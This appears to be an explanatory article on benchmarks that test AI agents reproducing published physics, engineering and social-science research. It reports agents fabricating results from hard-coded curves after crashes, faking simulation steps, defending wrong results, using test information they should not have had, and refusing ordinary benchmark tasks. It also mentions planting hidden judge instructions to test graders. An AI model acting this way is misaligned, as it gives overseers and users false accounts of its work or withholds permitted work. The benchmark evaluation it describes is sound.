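PRBench has 30 tasks from 11 subfields of physics, each based on one published paper. More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed the tasks. They chose papers whose main results need substantial computing, usually with five to ten figures or tables to check. They left out papers that omit essential details or rely on other papers for key steps of the method.

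The agent gets the paper and instructions on what to calculate. It has to write an analysis of the method, a working program, and data files with the results. Depending on the task, it has 13 minutes to six hours and 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory.

Before a task entered the benchmark, experts reproduced the paper from start to finish. This showed that the task is possible and produced the reference numbers for grading. The designers stored these numbers as tables because a model that reads values off a chart can easily misread an axis. The tolerance depends on the task and is wider for simulations that use random numbers than for those that should give the same answer every time. The reference files reach the agent's computer only after the agent has finished.

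A model judge then gives four scores, which have very different weights. The best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex scaffold:

| What the judge scores | Weight | Score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 0.05 | 78 | 3.9 |
| Correctness of the code | 0.30 | 43 | 12.9 |
| Accuracy of the data | 0.60 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 0.05 | 92 | 4.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 34.0 |

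With equal weights, the same work would have scored 58.5%. The designers' weights make more sense for a test of reproduction, since a complete set of files with the wrong numbers is of little use. But even 34% slightly overstates how well the agent reproduced the results, because its score for the data was only 21%.

The same model scored 28.5% in the OpenCode scaffold, and four other models scored between 17.9% and 20.6% there. PRBench's threshold for a complete reproduction is 0.9, and no agent reached it on any task. An agent that could complete one task in ten would still have about a 4% chance of completing none of the 30 tasks, so the true rate was probably low but may not have been zero. These models are older than the ones tested on PaperBenchX.

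### Errors that don't stop the program

In one PRBench task, the agent had to calculate a susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material responds to a disturbance. Its program had the right structure, but one term lacked a factor of i, the square root of −1. Every value in its results was NaN ("not a number").

Computers use NaN for the result of an undefined operation, such as zero divided by zero. Most scientific software stores the NaN and carries on. Nearly any later calculation that uses it gives another NaN, so one bad value can spread through a whole table while the program finishes normally.

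Anyone who opens that table can see that something went wrong, but other errors produce ordinary numbers. In a task about laser pulses, the agent forgot to reorder its data before a Fourier transform, which converts a list of frequencies into a signal over time. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds (half a trillionth of a second), so the output was almost all zeros. In a task about electrons escaping from atoms in a strong laser field, the agent reversed a condition and left out the main ways they escape.

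None of these mistakes triggers an error, because a program with a wrong sign or a missing factor still runs but solves a different equation. SWE-bench agents can catch some of their mistakes by running a project's existing tests, but a new simulation has no tests unless the agent writes them.

A wrong program can even get some answers right. One task used the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method to model atomic nuclei. The protons and neutrons move in a field they create themselves, so the program has to guess the field, calculate how the particles behave in it, update the field, and repeat until it stops changing. The agent instead calculated each particle's behavior in a fixed field. Its values for the size of the nuclei and their total binding energy were reasonably close. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV,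 because they depend on parts of the field the agent had left out. An agent that checked only the binding energies would have concluded that its program worked.

Agents also replaced unusual methods with familiar ones, as models did on SciCode. One paper simulated quarks on a grid and described them by their mass. The agent instead used κ, the quantity modern programs use. It then misread the paper's symbol k as κ, when k stood for the strength of the force between quarks.

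A small mistake in a simulation can be harder to notice than a large one. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 1 femtosecond do no real harm. Steps of 10 crash the program, so the user finds out at once, but steps of 3 let it finish with corrupted results.

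### Finding silent errors

Physicists look for silent errors by running a new program on a simple case with a known answer, or by checking that the results stay the same on a finer grid. PRBench reports almost no such checks in the agents' logs. In one task on electromagnetic fields, the agent's scripts ran to the end without producing any output, and even then the agent didn't find the cause.

Asking the agent whether its simulation is right may not help either. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defend a wrong result with sophisticated, consistent arguments and only get better at defending it when questioned further.

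An automatic check is possible for some software. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, built one for MOOSE, a simulation program in which users combine ready-made blocks. Each block adds a known term to the equation, so the checker can read the whole equation from the input file and compare it with the intended one without running the simulation or querying a model. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites of expert-written files. Of 1,313 changes that altered the physics, it flagged 1,286 and accepted none.

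This works only if the checker has the right equation. If a model derived the equation from the request and got it wrong, the checker could carry that error into the code. Equations are also much harder to extract from the free-form programs that PRBench agents write than from a list of standard blocks.

### Output files filled with invented data

Some PRBench agents made up their results. The clearest case comes from a task about chains of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets. A chain of n spins has 2ⁿ possible arrangements, about a million for 20 spins and a trillion for 40. The paper's method, DMRG (density matrix renormalization group), handles long chains by keeping only the most important combinations. After a warm-up phase, it sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve the selection.

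The agent wrote a program that appeared to have all these parts, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The plotting scripts didn't use the simulation's results and instead filled the output files with smooth decay curves whose rates the agent had hard-coded. The files had the right columns, but in several figures the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

PRBench's designers saw the same sequence in several tasks. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, then ran into a crash, a calculation that didn't converge, or a program that was too slow. Instead of finding the cause, it generated the output files from a simple formula, a fitted curve or typed-in numbers, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The designers think agents gradually drift away from their instructions during long runs. That may be right, but the logs would look much the same if an agent remembered the rule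 but prioritized producing a complete set of files.

The designers found that runs with invented data had very low accuracy scores, but this covers only the cases they caught. An agent could get accurate values without simulating anything by carefully copying a curve from the paper, and a judge would have to notice the copying in the code.

Judges differ in how well they catch invented results and placeholder code. In April 2026, Ai2 replaced the model that grades complete research projects in AstaBench, its suite of science tests. The new judge penalized both more reliably than the old one, which had presumably given some of that work credit.

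### PaperBenchX: when the software is part of the problem

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 93 papers and ten scientific software environments. It follows PaperBench, which covers only machine learning, in using a submission script, reproduce.sh, and weighted rubrics.

Engineers usually simulate an antenna with a package such as HFSS, which calculates how radio waves behave around a given shape, rather than writing their own program. Other researchers use Lumerical or Meep for light, PySCF for molecules, and Quantum ESPRESSO for crystals. Each package has its own way of describing the object, its surroundings and the source of the waves, and its own settings for how finely to divide space and when to stop calculating.

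These choices are part of the science because they affect the result. If an agent connects an antenna to its power source in the wrong place, HFSS will correctly calculate the behavior of a different antenna. If the agent models the right antenna but divides space too coarsely, the package may return a smooth, convincing curve with its peak in the wrong place. Papers often omit such details and assume readers can fill them in from experience, so the agent has to know the package as well as the physics.

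*FermiLink* (2026) gives some support for this. Its scaffold gives an agent separate collections of knowledge about roughly 50 scientific packages to consult as it works. In a smaller test with ten packages, guidance from human experts made the simulations more faithful.

PaperBenchX covers 12 research areas, but 70 of its 93 tasks concern radio waves or light, for example in antennas, filters and optical chips. Another 17 come from computational chemistry, materials science and biology, and six from robotics. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well agents simulate electromagnetic devices.

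### Building and checking a task

An expert in the field chooses one claim and finds the passage, figure or table that supports it. The expert then sets the simulation conditions, lists acceptable alternative methods, and turns the requirements into a rubric. Across all tasks, the rubrics have 3,168 separately graded criteria, or about 34 per task.

The expert also writes a complete solution, which the agents never see. The designers run it once to show that the task is possible, then again from a clean copy of the environment, as they will later run the agents' work. They also grade sample submissions that are successful, partly successful or invalid, to check that the grading distinguishes them. Two other experts review the task. If anything changes after that, the designers repeat the checks that the change could affect.

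The agent gets the paper, the task instructions, an addendum that defines the scope and the required evidence, and a computer with the software installed. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7 hours.

Unlike ReplicationBench, PaperBenchX leaves the published results in the paper. This makes the task more realistic, because a researcher who repeats a simulation can normally see the original results. But the agent could copy a number from the paper, so a match means little by itself, and the agent has to supply evidence that its simulation produced the number.

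### An example: light caught in a grating

In one of the public tasks, the agent uses Meep to simulate light hitting a grating. The grating has six thin layers, with narrow air slots cut through all of them at regular intervals. Most of the light is reflected or passes straight through, but near certain wavelengths some of it gets caught and travels along the layers before leaking out. This effect, called a guided-mode resonance, causes a sharp feature in the spectrum.

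The agent has to simulate slots 30, 50, 70 and 150 nanometers wide, and a version without slots as a control. Without the slots, light from outside can't get caught in the layers, so the sharp features should disappear in the control.

Meep divides space into a grid and calculates the fields at each point in small time steps. If the agent puts the grid points 20 nanometers apart, the narrowest slot is only one and a half spacings wide. Meep will still produce a spectrum, but it may be inaccurate. To check, the agent can halve the spacing and run the simulation again. In two dimensions this means four times as many points and twice as many time steps, so the run takes about eight times as long. The agent has seven hours on eight processor cores, and its final calculations must finish in five hours, so it needs to plan these checks.

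The rubric covers three stages of the work:

| Stage | What it covers | Examples from the grating task |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | Whether the agent set up the right object | The simulated grating has six layers, and the slots go all the way through |
| Execution | Whether the required calculations really ran | The new run produces Meep logs, raw data and results on a finer grid |
| Validation | Whether the results are sound and support the claim | The power adds up, the results hold on a finer grid, and two ways of finding each resonance agree |

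The power check adds the reflected and transmitted shares of the light, which must total 100% because the layers absorb none. If an agent reports that 62% is reflected and 45% is transmitted, the total is 107%, so at least one figure is wrong, even if the 62% matches the paper exactly.

The agent can find a resonance by fitting a curve to the sharp feature in the spectrum, or by putting light into the grating and measuring how quickly it leaks out. Faster leakage means a broader feature, so the two results must be consistent and can be used to check each other. If a resonance is missing, or overlaps with another so much that the agent can't separate them, it must report the resonance as unresolved and may not fill in the published value.

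### The clean replay

As on PaperBench, only the results of a fresh run of reproduce.sh count as evidence. The grading software first deletes everything the agent's code produced, and the new run has no internet access.

A clean replay wouldn't catch the invented decay curves from PRBench, because a script can write the same curves again. PaperBenchX therefore also requires the simulator's logs and raw data, and the grading software checks whether they come from the new run and the right version of the device.

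A program checks whatever it can, such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation. It can use the agent's report to find evidence, but not as a substitute for missing evidence. The task score is a weighted average of the criteria, as on PaperBench. If a file is missing, the agent loses credit only for the criteria that depend on it.

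Wu and colleagues also tried to fool their own grading software with empty submissions, results copied from one version of a device to another, logs of simulations that had not converged, and reports with hidden instructions to the judge. These tests cover known tricks, but an agent may find others.

### Many good parts, few complete reproductions

Each of ten agents attempted every task once. The two GPT models worked in Codex and the others in Claude Code:

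| Model | Partial score | Complete reproductions, out of 93 | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
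| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5 | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7 | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

A reproduction counts as complete if it scores more than 90%. GPT-6 Astra had the best partial score, 59.08%, but completed only 13.98% of the tasks. For 71 of the tasks, no agent produced a complete reproduction. The other 22 tasks had 80 complete reproductions in total. At most two agents completed each of 11 of these tasks, so the other 11 account for at least 58 of the 80.

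Validation was the weakest stage for every agent. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution. These attempts averaged 58% on validation, and only 53 of them (17.4%) were complete reproductions.

The partial scores are much closer to the validation scores than to the modeling or execution scores, which suggests that the rubrics give validation about two-thirds of the total weight. If so, an agent with full marks for modeling and execution would still need about 85% on validation to pass.

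Conversely, an agent can pass with a noticeable fault in its model. Only 53 of the 80 complete reproductions are among the 304 attempts, so the other 27 scored below 80% on modeling, execution or both. "Complete" here means a high total score, so some of the evidence may still be missing.

Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio filters and similar surfaces to 84% for materials science. The materials average is weak evidence about the field as a whole because it covers only four tasks.

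Ai2 saw a similar gap on AstaBench's hardest test, where agents have to complete a whole research project. In August 2025, its best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly.

### Where the attempts went wrong

In one task, the agent had to simulate eight small antennas inside a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra ran both required simulations and met several criteria, including some for low interference between the antennas. But it defined a critical length as a parameter and didn't use it in the antenna's shape. The simulated antennas reflected the wrong amount of power at the frequencies that mattered, and the attempt scored 43.5%.

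网易's *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes an attempt by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to compare three antenna designs. The agent ran all three simulations and noticed that it had to correct the direction of a connection, but it did so after its last complete run and didn't recheck the whole workflow before submitting. It had also left a square out of a formula. It scored 13.2% overall and zero for validation.

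Another task covers 39 variants of a coupler, a part that brings light into an optical chip. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the best modeling score, 83.6%, but one of its main calculations returned NaN (not a number). Wu and colleagues recommend checking a single case before starting all 39, and stopping as soon as a NaN appears.

Taking more turns didn't reliably raise scores. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, but their scores were almost the same. DeepSeek averaged 373 and scored much lower. In a sample of 200 attempts by four models, running the simulations took more than half of the time. If an agent sets up the device incorrectly at the start, it spends that time computing accurate results for the wrong device.

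Other failures left no trustworthy result to judge. Some agents relied on saved results that prevented a proper replay, used information about the test that they shouldn't have had, or stopped before they had anything to submit. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these cases from an honest simulation that reached the wrong conclusion.

### How likely steps make an unlikely whole

An agent that is likely to get each step right can still be likely to fail a long task, as with SciCode's chains of functions. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 40-step task 13% of the time. To complete the 20-step task 90% of the time, it would need a 99.5% chance on each step.

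Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that when a task takes a person twice as long, an agent's probability of success falls to roughly its square.

The steps of a real simulation are far from independent, although the rule helps explain why partial and full success differ so much. GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on one PaperBenchX task in seven. If all 34 criteria in an average task had equal weight, and it met each one independently with a probability of 59%, it would score that high on about one task in 27,000.

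One reason is that some tasks are much easier than others. If an agent had a 99% chance of completing each step on half of its 20-step tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, it would complete 82% of the easier tasks and 1% of the harder ones, or 41% overall. If it had the average chance, 89.5%, on every step of every task, it would complete only 11%. Successes on PaperBenchX are concentrated in a few tasks, as one would expect if difficulty varies this much.

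Later steps in a task also depend on earlier ones. If the antenna has the wrong shape, every result calculated from it is suspect, so an agent can lose many points through one mistake. It can regain them all by noticing and correcting the mistake.

Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In experiments with simple repeated calculations, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. The effect may be smaller for the agents here, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

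The same step can become harder in a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models the same step-by-step task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the first steps of the longer version, even though those steps were identical in both. This was partly because the longer tasks came with longer lists to read.

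Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the success rates can't establish this. If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easier ones, so the risk can appear to fall even if it stays constant or rises within each task.

### How firm are these results?

GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the models tested. It ranked fourth, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself. But GPT-6 Astra, from the same developer, leads Claude Fable 5.1 by less than one percentage point, so a small bias toward that developer's models could account for the lead. Ai2's results could have a similar bias toward Claude, since its judge was a Claude model and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first for complete research projects.

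A judge's mistakes matter more for the full-success rate than for the partial score. If a perfect submission has 34 equally weighted criteria and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each one, the submission will score about 90% on average but miss the 90% threshold almost half the time. The automatic checks on PaperBenchX should reduce such errors, but they remain a risk, since PaperBench's judge was wrong about roughly one criterion in six. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues more broadly that reproduction benchmarks are weak wherever the grader is as easy to automate as the agent.

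Choosing a lower threshold would also raise the full-success rates, but most attempts did not come close to passing. Half scored 40% or less on validation, which makes up about two-thirds of the total score, so even full marks on the other two stages would bring them to no more than about 60%. The gap between partial and full success would therefore remain after a moderate change in the threshold.

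Refusals affect the ranking more. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Claude Fable 5 refused 13, and Claude Opus 5 took over each time. If Opus 5 scored its usual 52.5% on the tasks Fable 5.1 refused, it contributed about 6 of Fable 5.1's 58 points. Counting those refusals as zero would then put Fable 5.1 at about 52%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, while leaving the 11 tasks out would put it at about 59%, level with GPT-6 Astra. The fallback makes the score a poor measure of Fable 5.1 alone, though it is a sensible rule for someone who just wants the work done.

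Each agent also had only one attempt per task, so the difference between 13 and 12 complete reproductions is too small to show that one agent is better. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's full-success rate is about 8% to 22%. The results changed very little between the launch and the October 30 paper. On October 8, NetEase reported 70 unsolved tasks, compared with 71 in the paper, and the same scores for the leading agents.

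Some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty. The expert solutions are good evidence that each task is possible, but an expert can fill gaps in the instructions from their own knowledge. Faults of this kind went unnoticed in SciCode and CORE-Bench until agents became strong enough to expose them. Outsiders can inspect only the 12 public tasks. The rubrics and solutions for those tasks are now online, so later models could learn from them, while the other 81 tasks are better protected against contamination.

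The results also include no human baseline. An expert who writes a task and its solution is in a very different position from a researcher who has seven hours and is seeing the paper for the first time. On PaperBench, the best human attempts averaged 41% after 48 hours. Testing a few engineers who know HFSS or Meep but not the papers could show whether 59% is a weak or strong score.

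## Testing a claim on new data: ReplicatorBench

On ReplicationBench or PaperBenchX, an agent tries to get the original researchers' result. A test on new data checks whether those researchers were right. Suppose an agent repeats the invented stream study on thirty other streams and gets a slope of 0.05, too close to zero to count as evidence of warming. That answer would fail a hidden-number task, since the published slope is 0.42, but it may be correct in a replication, because the published pattern may not hold in other streams.

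The agent also has more to decide. It has to find data that measure the same things in a different sample, set out in a plan what would count as success, and reach a verdict. Choosing a fair test takes judgment too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to examine political behavior in the US. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim.

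ReplicatorBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, tests agents on published claims from the social and behavioral sciences. It includes claims that failed when human researchers tested them, so an agent can't do well by assuming that every published claim is true. An earlier benchmark, REPRO-Bench, also includes papers that vary in reproducibility, but it gives the agent the original data and code.

### Where the claims come from

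The tasks come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, helped run it. Research teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

Each team first wrote a detailed plan. Independent reviewers criticized it, along with an author of the original paper if one agreed to take part. The team then preregistered the plan by filing it in an online archive before doing the research, so that nobody could quietly change the test after seeing the results. About 55% of the claims replicated, meaning that the new data showed a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Another 9% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

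Each of these teams left a plan, data, code and a final report, so Nguyen and colleagues can compare an agent's work with a human team's at several points. Nguyen and colleagues kept only claims that had complete enough records and that a single quantitative check could settle. They left out experiments because an agent can find existing survey data online but can't recruit participants.

The first version of ReplicatorBench had 19 claims, 14 of which had replicated, so an agent that always answered "yes" would have been right 74% of the time. The later version has 39 claims. Nguyen and colleagues count 20 that met the human team's criteria and 19 that did not, so an agent that always gave the more common answer would now be right 51% of the time.

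### What the agent gets at each stage

| Stage | What the agent receives | What it submits | What the graders compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The paper, the claim and internet access | A 24-item summary of the original study, and links to new data | Experts' summaries, and the human team's data sources |
| Design | The new data, and usually code | A 30-item plan | The human team's preregistered plan |
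| Execution | The same files, on a computer without internet access | Results and logs | Ten yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent debugged its code |
| Interpretation | Everything from the earlier stages | A 13-item report with a verdict | The human team's final report |

GPT-4o grades everything except the links and the verdict. It gives each item in the summary, plan and report up to 3 points for how well the item matches the human version.

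The agent receives the human team's data at the design stage even if its search didn't find them, so a failed search can't ruin the rest of the attempt. In the main test it also gets code from the original authors or the human replicators. Much of the work is therefore closer to re-running a replication than to designing one. In a harder setting, the agent must write the code itself, as in Kohler and colleagues' test on original data.

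Nguyen and colleagues also ask the agent to preregister its plan. This is a good way to test whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it, but it offers less protection than a human preregistration written before data collection, because the agent already has the data and can explore them while it writes.

To pass, a claim's effect must be statistically significant at the 5% level and show the same pattern as the original. In an example from the templates for the agent's reports, the original study found that income per acre was 566.5 higher (standard error 209) in villages where low-caste households are dominant, and the replication finds a significant difference of 450. The claim passes, although 450 is 21% lower than the original and would fail a 15% tolerance. If the agent can't reach a verdict, its answer counts as wrong.

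### One case from claim to verdict

In one case, the analysis relates people's trust in parliament to their concern about immigration, adjusting for factors such as happiness and satisfaction with the economy. The variable names match those of the European Social Survey, a large survey repeated every two years. The agent read the paper, looked at the data and decided that they contained the necessary variables. It then had to translate the existing program from R into Python.

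The R program starts by loading a file called "data_clean_5pct.rds". The agent left out that step and wrote its Python program as if the data were already in memory as "data_clean". When the agent ran the program, it got an error because "data_clean" was not defined.

The agent correctly worked out that it had forgotten to load the data. But it added a line that loads "data_clean.rds" instead of the file with "_5pct" in its name. A file called "data_clean.rds" was also in the folder, so the program ran to the end on the wrong data. The log showed a successful run, and the agent reached the wrong verdict.

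If the wrong file had not existed, the program would have crashed again and the agent would have had another chance to check the name. Agents handle crashes fairly well. In another case, GPT-4o couldn't build its software environment because one package was incompatible with its version of Python. It read the error message, changed the package from version 1.7.1 to 1.7.3, and got the analysis to run.

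### High marks for running the code, but less reliable verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models in their own scaffold, ReplicatorAgent, with all code translated into Python. The scores for each stage are out of 100:

| Model | Summary of the study | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Correct verdicts, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 (77%) |
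| o3 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 (62%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 (49%) |

GPT-5 and o3 did almost everything the execution checks required but still got 9 and 13 verdicts wrong, respectively. GPT-5-mini scored 87 for interpretation, yet its verdicts were slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. The interpretation score can be this high even when the verdicts are poor because most of its 13 items cover other things, such as a summary of the original results or a list of departures from the plan.

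Fewer errors didn't reliably lead to better verdicts either. In the logs for the original 19 studies, o3 had 35 errors and GPT-4o had 193, mostly from loading and handling data. But o3 got only two more verdicts right than GPT-4o on the full set of 39 studies.

With so few claims, chance could explain much of the difference between models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%, which is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4o's 24 correct answers out of 39 are much weaker evidence of skill, since coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in ten. GPT-5's lead over o3 is also uncertain. Even if GPT-5 was right on every claim that o3 got right, plus four more, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

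The published averages also fit a split of 18 claims to 21 rather than 20 to 19. On that split, always giving the more common answer would score 54%, and GPT-5 would have been right on 16 of the 18 claims in the smaller group but 14 of the 21 in the larger one. The averages don't show which group had replicated, so anyone who wants to use the agent can't tell whether it approved a third of the failed claims or rejected a third of the sound ones.

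All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. In June 2026, the Center for Open Science announced in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had accepted ReplicatorBench. The leaderboard may eventually include scores for newer models if it resumes adding them.

### How much the stage scores depend on the judge

When Nguyen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge, many of the stage scores fell sharply. Design scores, which had ranged from 69 to 84, fell to between 43 and 54. For interpretation, the o3 agent fell from first to third, and the GPT-5 agent rose from second to first. On 128 items, GPT-4o's verdicts correlated more closely with people's (0.66) than GPT-5's did (0.53), so GPT-4o was the better judge, though the people agreed only moderately among themselves. Execution scores changed much less,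 and the GPT-5 agent still earned 94, so the finding that the better agents can run the computation doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

Scoring the process can also reward one way of dividing up the work over another. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 for design, partly because it left tasks such as inspecting the data until the execution stage. Nguyen and colleagues examined its work and concluded that it had organized the job differently rather than failed at it.

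They also compared Python with the programs' original languages. Translation helped agents avoid installation problems, and GPT-5's execution score rose from 78 to 94. Nguyen and colleagues warn that translation can introduce errors, as it did in the case about trust in parliament. On balance it seems to have helped, since the verdicts of GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o all improved. (Nguyen and colleagues measured this with F1, averaged over the two possible verdicts. It rose from 75 to 84 for GPT-5, from 56 to 62 for o3, and from 45 to 60 for GPT-4o.)

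By contrast, without the code, GPT-5 spent more time exploring the data and wrote better plans, but its interpretations and verdicts got worse.

### Finding new data

The search for data was the agents' weakest stage. The results for this stage appear to cover the 19 studies in the benchmark's first version. GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's data sources for 12 studies, and the other three models each did so for 11. No model found all the sources for more than three studies. OpenAI's models adapted for search did no better, and the best of them, o3-deep-research, found at least one source for 10 studies.

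These scores are low even though the matching criteria are lenient. For example, if the human team used a particular US Census Bureau page of county population figures, a link to the front page of the Bureau's data site counts as correct. GPT-5 also suggested many sources the human team had not used, and only 7% of its links matched.

But a link that doesn't match may still point to usable data, since several surveys may ask the same question. An agent that finds a suitable dataset the human team never considered gets no credit for it, so the scores probably understate how often agents find usable data. A fairer test would have experts check whether each suggested dataset measures the right variables in a suitable new sample.

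The search also creates a risk of contamination. SCORE has put its materials online, so an agent might find the verdict in the human team's report before running anything. Future models may also have been trained on the reports, and a yes-or-no verdict is easier to memorize than a table of coefficients.

### When the answer key is one replication

A human team's verdict comes from a single study, which may be misleading. The SCORE researchers emphasize that a failed replication does not prove the original claim wrong. The team may have been unlucky with its sample, or an unnoticed difference between the two studies may have changed the result. A successful replication doesn't prove the claim right either, because both studies may share the same flaw.

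Statistical power gives an idea of how large the problem could be. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists. For SCORE replications with existing data, the kind ReplicatorBench uses, median power was about 84% if the true effect was three-quarters of the published size. Suppose two teams independently test such an effect, each with an 84% chance of finding it. They will reach the same verdict only 73% of the time:

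0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

So a perfect agent that collected its own data would disagree with the human team on about a quarter of these claims. Many true effects may also be smaller than this example assumes. Across SCORE, the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested this more systematically with simulations based on the SCORE data. At typical sample sizes, no method for judging replication reliably gave a conclusive result from one original study and one replication. Combining each pair of studies and correcting for possible bias in the original gave evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. Some claims that failed to replicate may therefore describe real but small effects.

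ReplicatorBench avoids part of this problem by giving the agent the human team's data. If the team had an unlucky sample, the agent has the same one and should reach the same verdict. But a high score then shows only that the agent can reach the team's conclusion from the same data, not that it can tell whether a claim is true.

Researchers using the same data can still reasonably disagree about how to analyze it. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, other researchers evaluated whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate, but the study still concluded that nobody should simply assume a result from a single analysis is robust. An agent that writes its own code might make a defensible choice and get a p-value of 0.06 where the human team got 0.04, and its verdict would then count as wrong on ReplicatorBench.

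Nguyen and colleagues address these difficulties mainly by choosing cases in which each claim has a single check and a clear criterion, and the human team fixed its plan in advance. They also grade each stage, so an agent can earn credit for sound work even if its verdict differs. They acknowledge that 39 cases is few, but say that well-documented replications are scarce and that they preferred quality to quantity.

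This is a reasonable defense of the benchmark's size, but a criterion fixed in advance can't show whether another good team would have reached the same verdict. SCORE may already have evidence on that, because it ran several replications with different designs for 15 claims. If those replications often disagree, it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to match any one of them nearly every time.

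In October 2026, the Center for Open Science was still developing a second benchmark to test robustness, meaning whether a result survives different but equally reasonable analyses of the same data. According to its project page, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the benchmark will examine whether agents make consistent, justified and transparent choices, or whether their results vary as much as those of human analysts. For the wider project, the center's *From Open Science to AI* describes a human baseline in which expert teams assess some of the papers without knowing which ones other researchers are testing.

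## Matching or beating a paper's score: NatureBench, FrontierCS 2 and ReproBAIT

NatureBench, FrontierCS 2 and ReproBAIT all take tasks from published studies but score an agent on how well its program performs, much as MLE-bench does with Kaggle competitions. An agent can get full marks without doing what the original researchers did, so a benchmark built from research papers doesn't necessarily test reproduction.

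Where a benchmark gets a task doesn't determine how it defines success. A benchmark based on the invented stream study could ask an agent to recover the slope or to predict water temperatures more accurately than the hydrologists did, but only the first task requires the agent to reproduce their analysis.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | What earns full credit | Can a different method earn it? |
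|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | A high place on the human leaderboard | Yes |
| PaperBench | Machine-learning papers | Meeting every criterion in the rubric | Rarely |
| ReplicationBench | Astrophysics papers | The published numbers, within a tolerance | Only if it gives the same numbers |
| NatureBench | Papers in Nature-family journals | The published score or better | Yes |
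| FrontierCS 2 | Code released with computer-science papers | Meeting a threshold on every metric | Yes |
| ReproBAIT | Papers about biological AI tools | No pass mark, only a comparison with the released tool | Yes |

### NatureBench: the data without the paper

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 tasks, selected from about 5,500 papers in ten Nature-family journals and covering areas such as cell biology, protein science and physics. A paper qualified only if it claimed the best result so far on some measure of quality, a program could calculate that measure, and the data were public and no larger than 50 gigabytes. These rules exclude laboratory work and pure theory, and they favor papers that are already close to machine learning. *Nature Machine Intelligence* supplied 36 of the tasks.

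The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper, and the designers remove anything that would identify the paper or its method. It has four hours, at most one GPU and no web search. A separate scoring service holds the test answers. The agent can submit any number of times, and it gets its exact score on the test data each time.

That feedback makes the target easier to reach. An agent that submits thirty slightly different models and keeps the best partly selects for luck on that test set. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and found that frequent submission was almost always legitimate, but even honest trial and error can fit a model to the test data.

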